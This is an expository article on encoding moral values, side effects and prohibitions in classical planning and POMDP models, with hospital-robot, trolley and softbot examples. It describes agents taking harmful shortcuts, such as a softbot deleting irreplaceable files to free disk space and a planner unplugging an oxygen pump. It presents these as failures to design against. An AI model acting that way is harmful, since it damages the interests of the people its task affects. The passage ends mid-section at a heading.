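# Representing ethical constraints and side effects in classical planning and POMDP models

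## Planning models and the moral terms used with them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance what an agent should do. A person models a small world by listing the facts that can hold in it, the actions available to the agent, and what each action changes. A program called a planner then searches the model for a way of acting that reaches a goal or collects as much reward as possible. Such problems arise in delivery robots, factory controllers and navigation systems.

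A planning model has no built-in notion of wrongdoing or harm. The planner ranks plans or policies only by the goal or the reward, so it rates a plan that breaks a vase the same as an equally short plan that leaves the vase intact. The vase example comes from a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and others. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, brought it into classical planning in 2022, along with the earlier paper's warning that an objective may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". It also suggests that planning researchers had paid the problem little attention because people usually write planning models by hand for one task and often leave out the symbols that would record an unwanted change. A model with no symbol for the vase cannot represent the vase being broken.

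To make a planner respect ethical limits, a modeler has to add the facts the model lacks and specify which of them matter morally. Planning research provides the terms for those facts, and moral philosophy provides the terms for what matters. The two fields use "side effect" to mean different things.

### The STRIPS task

The oldest planning model still in everyday use comes from the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a problem solver, then only partly built, for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. They described each action by a precondition, an "add list" of statements that become true and a "delete list" of statements that may no longer hold. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) says this scheme greatly influenced PDDL, the language planning researchers now use to write most of their problems.

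The modern version is simpler than the original, which used full first-order logic. Its building block is the fluent, a proposition about the world that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent missing from the set is false. A STRIPS task then has four parts: a finite set of fluents F, an initial state I, a set of actions A, and a goal G, which is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. Each action *a* comes with preconditions Pre(*a*), an add list Add(*a*) and a delete list Del(*a*). The agent can take the action in state *s* only if every precondition is in *s*, and the next state is

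δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the fluents on its delete list from the state, then adds those on its add list. The order matters only when a fluent is on both lists, in which case it ends up true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, whose last state contains the whole goal. The goal places no condition on any other fluent.

In this example, a hospital robot has to bring medicine to a ward. At the start, four fluents are true: robot-in-corridor, carrying-medicine, fire-door-closed and patient-asleep. The goal is the single fluent medicine-in-ward. The robot has two actions.

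| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter-ward | robot-in-corridor | robot-in-ward | robot-in-corridor, fire-door-closed |
| unload | robot-in-ward, carrying-medicine | medicine-in-ward | carrying-medicine |

Only enter-ward is possible at first. It removes robot-in-corridor and fire-door-closed and adds robot-in-ward, giving the state {carrying-medicine, patient-asleep, robot-in-ward}. Now unload is possible. It removes carrying-medicine and adds medicine-in-ward, giving the final state {patient-asleep, robot-in-ward, medicine-in-ward}. This state contains the goal, so enter-ward followed by unload is a plan.

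The plan also leaves a fire door open. Suppose the robot could close it from inside the ward with another action, close-fire-door. Adding this action at the end would give a three-action plan that reaches the same goal, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan would never return it. The model represents the open door, but the goal doesn't require the door to be closed, and closing it makes the plan longer.

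### What the action descriptions leave unsaid

The fluent patient-asleep does not appear in the table, and it was still true at the end. Under the frame assumption, anything not in an action's lists stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this assumption to escape the frame problem. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, which planned by proving theorems, the programmer had to write special axioms for everything an action did not change, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The program might then have to prove this again after every move. Nilsson and Fikes chose to list only the changes, which cut the search drastically.

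Leaving unchanged facts out of an action description is convenient, but it causes a problem for ethical purposes because the model treats any unlisted effect as one that does not happen. If the fire door bangs and wakes the patient, but whoever wrote enter-ward did not think of that, the patient stays asleep in every plan the planner evaluates. Moral rules added later cannot catch such a harm because the model has no way to produce it.

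Another limit of plain STRIPS is that an action has the same effects in every state where the agent can take it. But whether opening a door hurts anyone depends on who is behind it. A conditional effect can represent this. It pairs a condition with a result that follows only if the condition holds when the agent acts. For example, the robot's enter-ward action could have the conditional effect "if person-behind-door, then person-struck". Much of what people would call harm depends on circumstances in this way.

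Many models also replace true-or-false fluents with variables that take several values. *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* (Bäckström and Nebel, 1995) defines a SAS+ task over such variables. The robot's position becomes one variable with the values corridor and ward, so the robot cannot be in both places at once, and setting the new value removes the old one without a delete list. The paper's own example is a cappuccino machine, with a coffee filter that is fresh, used or empty and a cup that holds nothing, espresso or cappuccino. The simplest plan for a cappuccino has five actions. The paper also lists an equally valid plan with nine actions, in which the machine fills the filter, empties it unused and fills it again. The wasted coffee does not make this plan worse in the model, because no variable counts it.

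Classical planning also assumes that only the agent's actions change the world. Nothing changes while the agent is idle, so the agent can cause harm but never *allow* it. To represent this difference, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends SAS+ with conditional effects and exogenous events, which are changes the agent does not choose. Each event has a list of time points at which it occurs automatically if its preconditions hold, after the agent's action for that step has taken effect. Events in the same step may not interfere with one another. If the plan ends before the last scheduled event, empty actions fill the remaining steps so that the event can still occur.

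In the hospital example, the event might be that the patient's pain returns at step 3 unless the medicine is in the ward. The robot, or at least its designers, can now be held responsible if it stays in the corridor, and a rule about standing by while harm happens can now apply.

### Chance and hidden facts

STRIPS actions always have their listed effects, but real robots can overshoot a turn or mistake one corridor for another. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques from operations research into AI to handle such cases, and its definitions are still the usual ones.

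A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability of landing in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. R(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking *a* in *s*. Both depend only on the present state and action, never on the earlier history, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent may be unsure what its action will do but always knows what state it is in. Since events may not go as expected, a fixed sequence of actions is not much use, and the solution is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the reward it can expect over time:

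V(*s*) = R(*s*, π(*s*)) + γ Σ T(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) V(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest value in every state. Everything a designer cares about has to enter through R. An outcome that makes no difference to R, now or later, makes no difference to any value and so to no choice, which is the vase problem again in numerical form.

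A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, removes the assumption that the agent knows its state. It adds a set of observations and a function O(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent keeps a belief, written *b*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. A policy now gives an action for each belief. Nothing is lost by forgetting the rest: Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief already contains everything that past actions and observations could add about the present state. After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief *b′*:

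*b′*(*s′*) = O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum, this time over the states *s* the agent might have been in, gives the probability of *s′* before the observation. The factor O weights that probability by how well *s′* fits the observation. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the fire door example, the robot cannot see whether a person is behind the door. The designers estimate the probability at 0.1 from past traffic. The robot has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not someone is there. Using the sensor doesn't move anyone, so the prediction step leaves the belief that someone is there at 0.1.

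The sensor reports "clear" either when a person is there and it is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or when nobody is there and it is right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Given a "clear" report, the chance that a person is there is therefore 0.01 / 0.82, or about 0.012. If the sensor reports "person", a correct alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a false alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the chance that a person is there is 0.5.

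The belief in the second case is 0.5, although people often expect something near 0.9, because empty doorways are nine times as common as occupied ones here and produce as many false alarms as occupied ones produce real alarms. A second "person" reading would raise the belief to 0.9, and a "clear" reading after the first alarm would return it to 0.1, provided the sensor's errors are independent and nobody has moved between readings.

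What the robot does with a belief of 0.5 is a separate matter. Say the delivery earns a reward of 10, staying put earns nothing, and the designers have said nothing about striking people. Opening the door is then worth 10 whatever the sensor reports, and the robot has no use for the sensor at all. Let striking someone cost 100, and opening the door is worth about 8.8 after "clear" and −40 after "person", so the robot goes ahead in one case and holds back in the other. (Designers can also cap the chance of harm outright instead of putting a price on it.)

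In a more vivid version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent itself is at risk. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward of 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. With one step left and no idea where the tiger is, the agent listens, because opening a door is worth −45 on average and listening −1. With unlimited time, an agent that starts with no idea does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the margin rises to five. The agent is cautious only because of the penalty for meeting the tiger. If that penalty were zero, a blind guess with one step left would be worth 5 on average, while listening would still be worth −1.

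The 1998 model represents states as a plain list with no inner structure, which makes it harder to use for ethical work. Its authors also consider this a weakness. A factored state is described by the values of several variables, such as whether the fire door is closed and whether a person stands behind it. Designers need these variables to specify that it is bad for a person to be struck, whatever else is true in the state. Otherwise they have to assign a value to every combination of facts separately.

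### The moral principles in words

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral judgement into computer systems. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) places the field between computer science and moral philosophy. Philosophers usually state their principles for single acts. Lindner and colleagues restated several of them for whole plans, because an action that does some harm may be a necessary first step towards a much greater good, and judging that action alone would rule out the plan. Their wording is a fair guide to how planning researchers use moral terms.

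Utilitarianism looks only at outcomes: the agent ought to do whatever leads to the best overall result among the options it has. Deontology, as they use the word, looks only at the acts. An act is permissible if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever follows from it. (Philosophers mean more by deontology than this, including duties and rights that depend on circumstances. The thin version has the attraction that a modeller can simply mark an action as bad.)

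The do-no-harm principle forbids the agent from causing harm. An agent that does nothing always satisfies it, even if disaster follows, because the principle distinguishes causing harm from allowing it. A stricter principle, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids the agent from allowing harm it could have prevented. A more lenient one forbids only harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal.

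The doctrine of double effect combines several of these ideas to judge acts with both good and bad effects. Such an act is permissible if it is not wrong in itself, if the agent intends something good and nothing bad, if no bad effect is a means to the goal, and if the good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones. Two short stories show why the condition about means usually decides the disputed cases. Both belong to the literature on the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot.

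In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person.

In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is again heading for five people, and a big man is standing on a footbridge over the track. The only way to save the five is to push him off the bridge, so that his body stops the trolley, which will kill him.

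The switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem both weigh one death against five, yet many people judge them very differently. Utilitarianism requires the agent to throw the switch and to push the man. Do-no-harm forbids both. The Asimov rule permits nothing in either case, not even inaction, because every option leaves someone dead whom another option would have saved. Double effect permits throwing the switch because the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. It forbids the push because the man's body on the track saves them. Lindner and colleagues also assume that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong in itself, which gives double effect a second reason to forbid it and means that deontology forbids it too. They then write both cases as small planning tasks, with the trolley's movement as an exogenous event.

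### Two meanings of "side effect"

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change that a plan causes and that its goal did not specify, whether the change is good or bad. Under this definition, the hospital robot's two-action plan has four side effects: the robot is in the ward, it is no longer in the corridor, it no longer carries the medicine, and the fire door is open. Only the open fire door would trouble anyone. A side effect can also be welcome, or welcome to some and not to others. In their example, a robot finishes its task still holding a screwdriver, which may be useful to the robot but hinders everyone else who needs one.

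In ethics, "side effect" is a term from the doctrine of double effect and has a much narrower meaning than in planning. A harm is a mere side effect if the agent foresees it but neither intends it nor uses it as a means. In the trolley problem, the death on the side track is a mere side effect, but the death of the man pushed off the footbridge is a means, because the rescue depends on it.

A planner would list both deaths as side effects, because the goal in each story is that the five survive and neither death is part of that goal. A reader thinking of the doctrine of double effect could take the entry "side effect: one man dead" as a point in favour of pushing him, when the doctrine counts against it.

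The planning definition of a side effect can also miss effects that may matter morally. When Klassen and colleagues apply their definition to STRIPS, they compare the state at the end of the plan with the state at the start. If the robot wakes the patient on its way in and he falls asleep again before the plan ends, the comparison finds no change to patient-asleep, though a moral assessment might well count the sleep he lost. The ethical meaning of "side effect" also depends on what an agent foresees and intends, and a planner does neither in the ordinary sense. Lindner and colleagues use the goal in place of the intention. The nearest substitute for foresight is whatever follows from the model, which includes every consequence its author wrote down, however remote, but omits any the author forgot.

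## Choosing the facts the model records and giving them moral values

Suppose the hospital robot is carrying blood and can sound a horn to clear people out of its way. Beside the operating theatre, the horn might startle a surgeon during an operation. If the model has no fluent for this, a designer can neither forbid it nor count it against the plan, just as with the broken vase. If a nurse later asks why the robot used its horn, an explanation drawn from the model will include the blocked corridor but not the surgeon.

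*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives a robot much like this one three fluents that it doesn't need for making deliveries: "delayed", "annoyed" and "dangerous". Asking people to move makes "delayed" true, sounding the horn makes "annoyed" true, and sounding it near the theatre also makes "dangerous" true. These fluents only record what the robot has done, so that moral values can refer to it.

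Recording only "dangerous" is enough to rule out the horn near the theatre, but too coarse to explain who was in danger or of what. A modeller who wants that explanation needs a fluent such as surgeon-startled. Each extra fluent adds checking, because someone has to decide whether each action changes it. With 20 actions and 30 fluents, there are 600 pairs to check.

### Indirect consequences

Many of these pairs are easy to overlook because the action changes the fluent only indirectly. A ward is safe from smoke while its fire door is closed, so opening the door also exposes the ward. If the model has a fluent ward-exposed, then enter-ward and every other action that leaves the door open, such as wheeling a bed through, must add it, and close-fire-door must delete it. Researchers call the difficulty of capturing all such indirect changes the ramification problem. It is the counterpart of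 the frame problem, which concerns the facts an action does not change.

Suppose the modeller lists ward-exposed as an effect of enter-ward but omits it from wheel-bed-through. A planner set up to keep the ward safe will treat the bed action as harmless and choose it over actions whose descriptions are complete. This omission does more damage than a random error would, because the search favours plans that use the misdescribed action. Omitting the deletion of ward-exposed from close-fire-door has the opposite effect. The ward stays exposed in the model however often the robot closes the door, so the planner has no reason to include that step.

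An axiom avoids both mistakes. It is a rule for deriving one fact from others, here "ward-exposed is true exactly when fire-door-closed is false". The planner applies the rule in each state, so no action has to list ward-exposed as an effect. PDDL supports such rules as derived predicates. However, an axiom only works for facts that the current state determines. If the door wakes a patient, the patient will still be awake after the noise stops, so waking has to be an effect of some action or event.

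Indirect effects can also conflict, when one part of an action makes a fact true and another part makes it false. In the STRIPS definition used here, the fact ends up true. Grandi and colleagues instead let the fact keep its old value, and Lindner and colleagues don't allow an action to have contradictory effects in the same state. A modeller who copies an action from one formalism to another may therefore get a different final state and a different moral assessment.

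### A number for each action and each fact

Lindner and colleagues assign moral values with a utility function *u*, which gives a real number to every action the agent can choose and to every fact. A fact is a variable with one of its values, such as fire-door=open. A negative number means morally bad, zero means indifferent and a positive number means good. Exogenous events get no number, since the agent doesn't choose them. The values −1, 0 and 1 would be enough to separate good from bad, but utilitarian judgments also require comparing how good or bad things are.

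The value of a plan's consequences is the sum of the values of all facts in its final state *sₙ*:

*u*(*sₙ*) = Σ *u*(*v*=*d*), over every fact *v*=*d* that is true in *sₙ*.

The values of the actions don't enter this sum. They are used by principles that judge acts in themselves, such as the thin version of deontology. An action may therefore be bad while all its effects are good, or neutral while one of its effects is terrible. For instance, a modeller could give −1 to telling a patient that a pill is a sweet and +3 to the patient having taken the pill. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to make the two kinds of value agree where that is desirable, and point out that sometimes it isn't. If an action inherited the value of its effects, a principle about acts would become another way of counting consequences. An action with conditional effects would also have no single value to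 inherit, because it does different things in different states. The drawback of setting the values separately is that nothing in the model shows whether a mismatch is deliberate or a typing error.

Adding up the values of facts also assumes that each fact contributes the same amount whatever else is true. Two drugs may each be worth +2 to a patient but be dangerous in combination. A state in which the patient has had both then scores +4, unless the modeller adds a fact for the combination, worth perhaps −10. Adding this fact brings back the ramification problem, because the action for giving either drug must now produce it if the patient has already had the other.

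*Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal version of the paper. The scheme was still in use in 2022, when *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* applied the same function and final-state sum to models in which each variable is either true or false.

### The two trolley cases in full

The model by Lindner and colleagues has four variables in the switch case and two in the footbridge case. The variable "man" stands for the one person and "men" for the five.

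| | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | man (alive, dead); men (alive, dead); tram (start, left, right); lever (left, right) | man (onBridge, deadOnTrack); men (alive, dead) |
| Initial state | man=alive, men=alive, tram=start, lever=right | man=onBridge, men=alive |
| Goal | men=alive | men=alive |
| Agent's action | pull: moves the lever to the other side | push: possible if man=onBridge; sets man=deadOnTrack |
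| Exogenous event "advance" | At times 1 and 2. From the start, the tram moves to the track the lever selects. If it is already on the right track, men becomes dead; if on the left track, man becomes dead. | At time 1. If man=onBridge, men becomes dead. |
| Value of the action | pull 0 | push −1 |
| Values of facts | man=alive 1, man=dead −1, men=alive 5, men=dead −5, all others 0 | man=onBridge 1, man=deadOnTrack −1, men=alive 5, men=dead −5 |

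If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the lever moves to the left. The tram runs onto the left track at time 1 and kills the man there at time 2. The final state contains man=dead (−1), men=alive (5), and the positions of the tram and lever (0), for a total of −1 + 5 = 4. If the bystander does nothing, the tram takes the right track and kills the five men there. The final state then contains man=alive (1) and men=dead (−5), for a total of 1 − 5 = −4.

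In the footbridge case, a push sets man=deadOnTrack at once. When the event comes at time 1, its condition man=onBridge is false, so the five survive and the total is again −1 + 5 = 4. Without the push, the event kills the five and the man stays on the bridge, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Neither total includes the −1 for the act of pushing.

The encodings need few facts and effects to represent indirect consequences. The description of pull includes only the lever, and the deaths follow from the event, so the modeller never has to list a death as an effect of pulling. The footbridge model has no variable for the trolley. The trolley's approach is the event, and the man's body stops it by making the event's condition false. A single fact, deadOnTrack, represents both the man's death and his position, which matters when a checker later tests whether his death was a means.

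Since the totals are identical, any principle that looks only at them must treat pulling and pushing alike.

If the one man's survival is worth *w* and his death −*w*, acting is worth 5 − *w* and not acting *w* − 5, so acting ranks higher for any *w* below 5. Moving the zero point can change whether an action is permissible even when the ranking stays the same. If the modeller gives survival no value and scores only the deaths, acting is worth −1 and not acting −5, so acting still ranks higher. But the doctrine of double effect, as Lindner and colleagues formalise it, requires a total above zero, so pulling the lever would now fail a test that it passed with the original numbers.

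### Harm that the plan later undoes

A sum over the final state leaves out anything that happened during the plan but left no trace at the end. For example, a robot with a low battery may find that the nearest socket powers a patient's oxygen pump. It can unplug the pump, charge itself and plug the pump back in, which takes three actions. Charging at a free socket down the hall takes four. The modeller has given +2 to a charged battery and −8 to the pump being off. Both plans end with the battery charged and the pump running, so both score +2, and a planner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter plan will unplug the pump.

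Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their version of do-no-harm accepts a harm if the plan undoes it later. *The First Law of Robotics*, a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, includes a version that rejects such harms. A model can account for them by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and that no later action can make false. Here, unplugging the pump would also add the fact patient-lacked-oxygen, worth −8. The three-action plan would then score 2 − 8 = −6, so the robot would go down the hall instead.

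If the pump is still off at the end, both bad facts hold in the repaired model and the plan loses 16 points. That may be right, since a lasting outage is worse than a brief one, but the modeller should choose it deliberately. Repeated outages are a worse problem, because the permanent fact is already true after the first one and the plan loses no more points for later ones. A variable that counts outages up to some limit, with a worse value at each step, would solve this. Similarly, an hour of pain relief that has worn off by the end of the plan adds nothing to the total unless some fact records it.

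An alternative is to score each step as it happens. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a judgement function that takes a state, an action and the next state and returns the moral worth of that transition. These scores are then added together, so a second outage lowers the total as much as the first, without any extra fluent. But the modeller can accidentally undo this advantage by defining the worth of a step as the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. The intermediate values then cancel, leaving the value of the last state minus that of the first. Plugging the pump back in would add 8 and cancel the loss. The total reflects the harm only if stopping it adds less than causing it subtracted.

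### Values as temporal formulas

Grandi and colleagues avoid permanent facts by judging the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic for finite sequences, a language for statements about what holds over time. It has operators for "in the next state" and "until", from which they derive F ("at some point") and G ("at every point from now on"). (The definition of G printed in the paper lacks a negation. G*p* should mean that "not *p*" never comes true.) The formula G¬pump-off is false for any plan in which the pump is ever off, however soon the robot plugs it back in.

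A conflict arises when no plan satisfies all of these formulas. To choose between plans in that case, Grandi and colleagues sort the values into ranks and compare the plans at the highest rank first, moving to a lower rank only if the plans are tied on every rank above it. Minimizing the number of violated values would not be enough by itself, because if the robot must either kill someone or leave a door open, each option violates exactly one value.

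They offer two ways of comparing plans within a rank. On the qualitative comparison, a plan is better if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better. The quantitative comparison counts the values each plan satisfies. In the trolley cases, suppose each of the six people has a formula, "this person is alive at every point", and all six formulas are in the same rank. Acting satisfies five formulas and doing nothing satisfies one, so acting is better on the quantitative comparison. On the qualitative comparison, neither plan is better, because each satisfies a formula that the other violates.

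In the paper's example, the blood delivery robot's highest value is avoiding danger, followed by avoiding annoyance. Its desires are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting called the degree of morality determines where these desires rank relative to the values. When the desires rank third, the robot asks anyone in its way to move, because using the horn would violate the value of avoiding annoyance. For an urgent delivery, the designers can move the desires up to second place. The robot then uses the horn, because both plans reach the destination but only the horn avoids delay. Near the operating theatre it goes back to asking, because the horn would be dangerous there and avoiding danger still ranks first. The paper recommends not allowing the desires to rank first, because that would put speed above safety.

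A program can compare two plans this way in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but deciding whether a better plan exists is in general as hard as classical planning itself. The 2022 paper is theoretical and leaves tests on robots to future work.

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) presents a later version that covers several agents acting at once and allows formulas about actions as well as facts. Its example is a childcare robot that shares out toys. The robot's values, from highest to lowest priority, are that each of two children has at least one toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children end up with the same number of toys. If there is only one toy and the robot is holding it, the best plan is to give it to one of the children. If equality is ranked first and the children's need for a toy last, the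 best plan is for the robot to keep the toy, because both children then have the same number, zero. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) addresses preferences among several temporal goals in MDPs.

### Weights against ranks

Ranks and weights can lead to different plans even when everyone agrees which values matter more. Suppose the robot has two routes to the ward. Driving past the operating theatre is dangerous but annoys nobody, while driving through the waiting room is safe but annoys twelve people. Avoiding danger has a weight of 10, and avoiding annoyance has a weight of 1 per person.

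| Route | Values satisfied | Total weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the theatre | 12 people spared annoyance | 12 | Chosen by weights |
| Through the waiting room | No danger | 10 | Chosen by ranks, with danger first |

Grandi and colleagues rejected weights in 2023 because they wanted a guarantee that a large number of lesser values, such as politeness, could never override a value as important as safety.

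Numerical weights can give the same guarantee while the model stays the same size. With a weight of 13, safety outweighs all twelve people in the waiting room. In general, weights reproduce a ranking by counts if the weight of each value is greater than the combined weight of everything ranked below it. If someone adds two more people to the waiting room in the model, 13 is again too small, and that person may not think to check it. A ranking doesn't need to be adjusted when people are added.

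Ranks allow no exceptions for small amounts. If danger ranks first, the slightest danger outweighs any amount of annoyance or delay. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that plans satisfy by degree. A patient who urgently needs the blood could die because the robot would not take a minor risk. The modeller can prevent this by also placing the patient's survival at the top, but has to think of it, just as the modeller has to think of each fluent the model needs.

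Several proposals combine the two methods. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), the agent maximises expected utility, but only among actions that satisfy the other ethical principles. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) assigns numbers to the values of state variables, such as 1 for winning a holiday in Hawaii, and separately prohibits outcomes that no amount of utility can make up for. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) uses an agent's weighted values to filter the facts a plan may bring about. In its test program, adding an action that leads to a filtered-out fact produces no new ethical plans.

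For a robot like the one in the hospital, it seems most sensible to rank a short list of grave harms above everything else and assign numbers to the rest. The planner then won't accept a grave harm in exchange for politeness, but can still use the numbers to make ordinary compromises.

### Where the values come from

None of this determines who should choose the numbers or ranks. Lindner and colleagues leave the choice to the modeller. Grandi and colleagues (2023) deliberately take no position on whether someone should impose the values or the agent should learn them.

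If the designer sets the moral values, somebody knows what each one is and can answer for it, but there are objections, some of them practical. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an experiment in which Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a version of Asimov's laws. A program predicted the results of each planned action and assigned a large negative utility to any violation, with the largest for harm to humans. The researchers had to code these utilities very carefully, and Nallur warns that a typing error could completely reverse the robot's priorities without stopping the program from running. Designers who use fixed rules also have to choose them in advance, so the rules tend to cover only the situations the designers anticipated.

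The people affected know things a designer has to guess, such as how unpleasant it is when a horn goes off behind them. But they want different things. A patient waiting for blood may well want the robot to sound its horn, while the surgeon will not. Adding up their ratings requires a common scale, so that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Asking for rankings instead still leaves open whose ranking the robot should follow. The 2023 toy-sharing model avoids this problem by assuming that all agents have the same values, which its authors hope to change.

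Learning moral values from people's judgments would avoid the need to invent numbers for them. Nallur reports that in 2006 Michael Anderson and others wrote a program that derived general rules from training cases in medical ethics, aiming for rules that trained ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program would advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The nurse could ignore this advice, and the team never tested the program with users on a ward. In 2022 Edmond Awad and others used data about when people find it acceptable to break a rule. Grandi and colleagues count this work among the closest to their own.

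Even when a system learns moral values, a designer still picks the cases and the people who judge them. Nallur points out that somebody also has to write the ethical utility function when an agent learns from rewards, as in a 2016 proposal by David Abel and others that treats ethical decisions as a POMDP. A learned value also can't refer to a fact that the model doesn't record.

When people disagree about a weight, a designer can first check whether the disagreement affects the robot's choice. In the waiting room example, the robot chooses a different route when the weight on danger passes 12. Weights of 13 and 50 give the same route, so the designer only needs to resolve the disagreement with people who would set the weight at 12 or below.

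## Forbidding actions and states in a classical planner

The simplest way to forbid actions is to give every action *a* a moral value *u*(*a*) and delete those with negative values before the search starts, so that the planner can return only plans made of good or neutral actions. A plan from another source can be checked action by action. Under the thin version of deontology that Lindner and colleagues use, a plan ⟨*a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁⟩ is permissible exactly when *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every *i*. This check takes time linear in the plan's length. In the trolley cases, it accepts pulling the lever and rejects pushing the man.

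A value attached to an action is the same in all circumstances. Sounding the horn is harmless in the lobby but dangerous beside the operating theatre, so a single value for sound-horn either bans it everywhere or allows it everywhere. The modeller can split it into two actions, one for each place, but the number of actions can double with each true-or-false fact that affects whether the horn does harm. Five such facts can turn one action into 32.

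Deleting an action also leaves open every other way of reaching the same result. A planner that can't unplug a patient's oxygen pump may still switch off the power to the whole room. Forbidding every state in which the pump is off rules out both actions, provided the modeller listed the pump turning off as an effect of each.

### Dont-disturb and restore

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) developed two ways to protect states in a classical planner. Their main example is a "softbot", a program that acts on a computer much as a robot acts in a room. When ordered to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot deletes irreplaceable files.

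The stricter constraint is dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Let *W*₀ be the initial state, *W*ⱼ the state after the plan's *j*-th action, and θ a substitution that replaces the variables in *C* with particular objects. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. Every instance of *C* that is true at the start must therefore stay true after every action. To protect files without a backup, the user sets *C* to "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file on the disk". The softbot may delete a file that is already on tape, because "*f* is on tape" stays true.

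The weaker constraint, restore(*C*), applies only to the final state *W*ₙ and makes an exception for the goal *G*:

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

With restore(compressed(*f*)), the softbot may uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again before it finishes. If the user's goal is to have that file uncompressed, the softbot may leave it that way.

Under restore(fire-door-closed), the hospital robot can enter the ward, unload the medicine and close the door behind it, but it has no plan under dont-disturb(fire-door-closed), because entering the ward opens the door. The stricter dont-disturb constraint is the better choice for the oxygen pump, since restore would permit a temporary outage.

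### Why the initial state is the reference point

Both definitions protect only what is true when the agent receives its orders. If the fire door is already open, neither constraint requires the robot to close it. Weld and Etzioni wanted the agent to avoid adding violations, without having to fix those caused by others.

This choice also guarantees that dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another. An agent can satisfy any set of them by doing nothing, which leaves every protected sentence as it was, though the goal may still be unreachable. Ordinary constraints, which require a sentence to be true over some period, can contradict one another, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no program can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent.

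They illustrate the point with dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), which they read as an order not to change *P* for any object. Under their definition, this constraint forbids nothing, because it protects only conditions that are true at the start, and a contradiction is never true. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)), would have the intended effect, and they are also consistent.

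Because the formal definition of dont-disturb looks at what was true at the start, it doesn't protect conditions that become true later. Suppose a robot gives a painkiller drip to a patient who was in pain at the start, then takes it away for another patient. Dont-disturb(pain-free) allows this, although Weld and Etzioni's informal wording, that no action may make *C* false, would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues object to this feature, and their own do-no-harm principle compares the plan with versions of it that leave out some actions. Similarly, a file that someone creates while the softbot is working has no protection, since it was neither on the disk nor on tape at the start.

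When constraints and orders conflict, Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. A softbot ordered to free disk space should refuse if it can do so only by deleting valuable files. It should still carry out an order that requires leaving a file uncompressed. The printed definition of restore doesn't quite cover this second case, because it allows *C* to be left unrestored only if the goal logically contradicts *C*. A goal of finding a message includes no condition on compression, even if the search leaves a file uncompressed. In that case, the ranking comes from their algorithm, which abandons any tidying it can't complete.

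### Four ways to deal with a threatened violation

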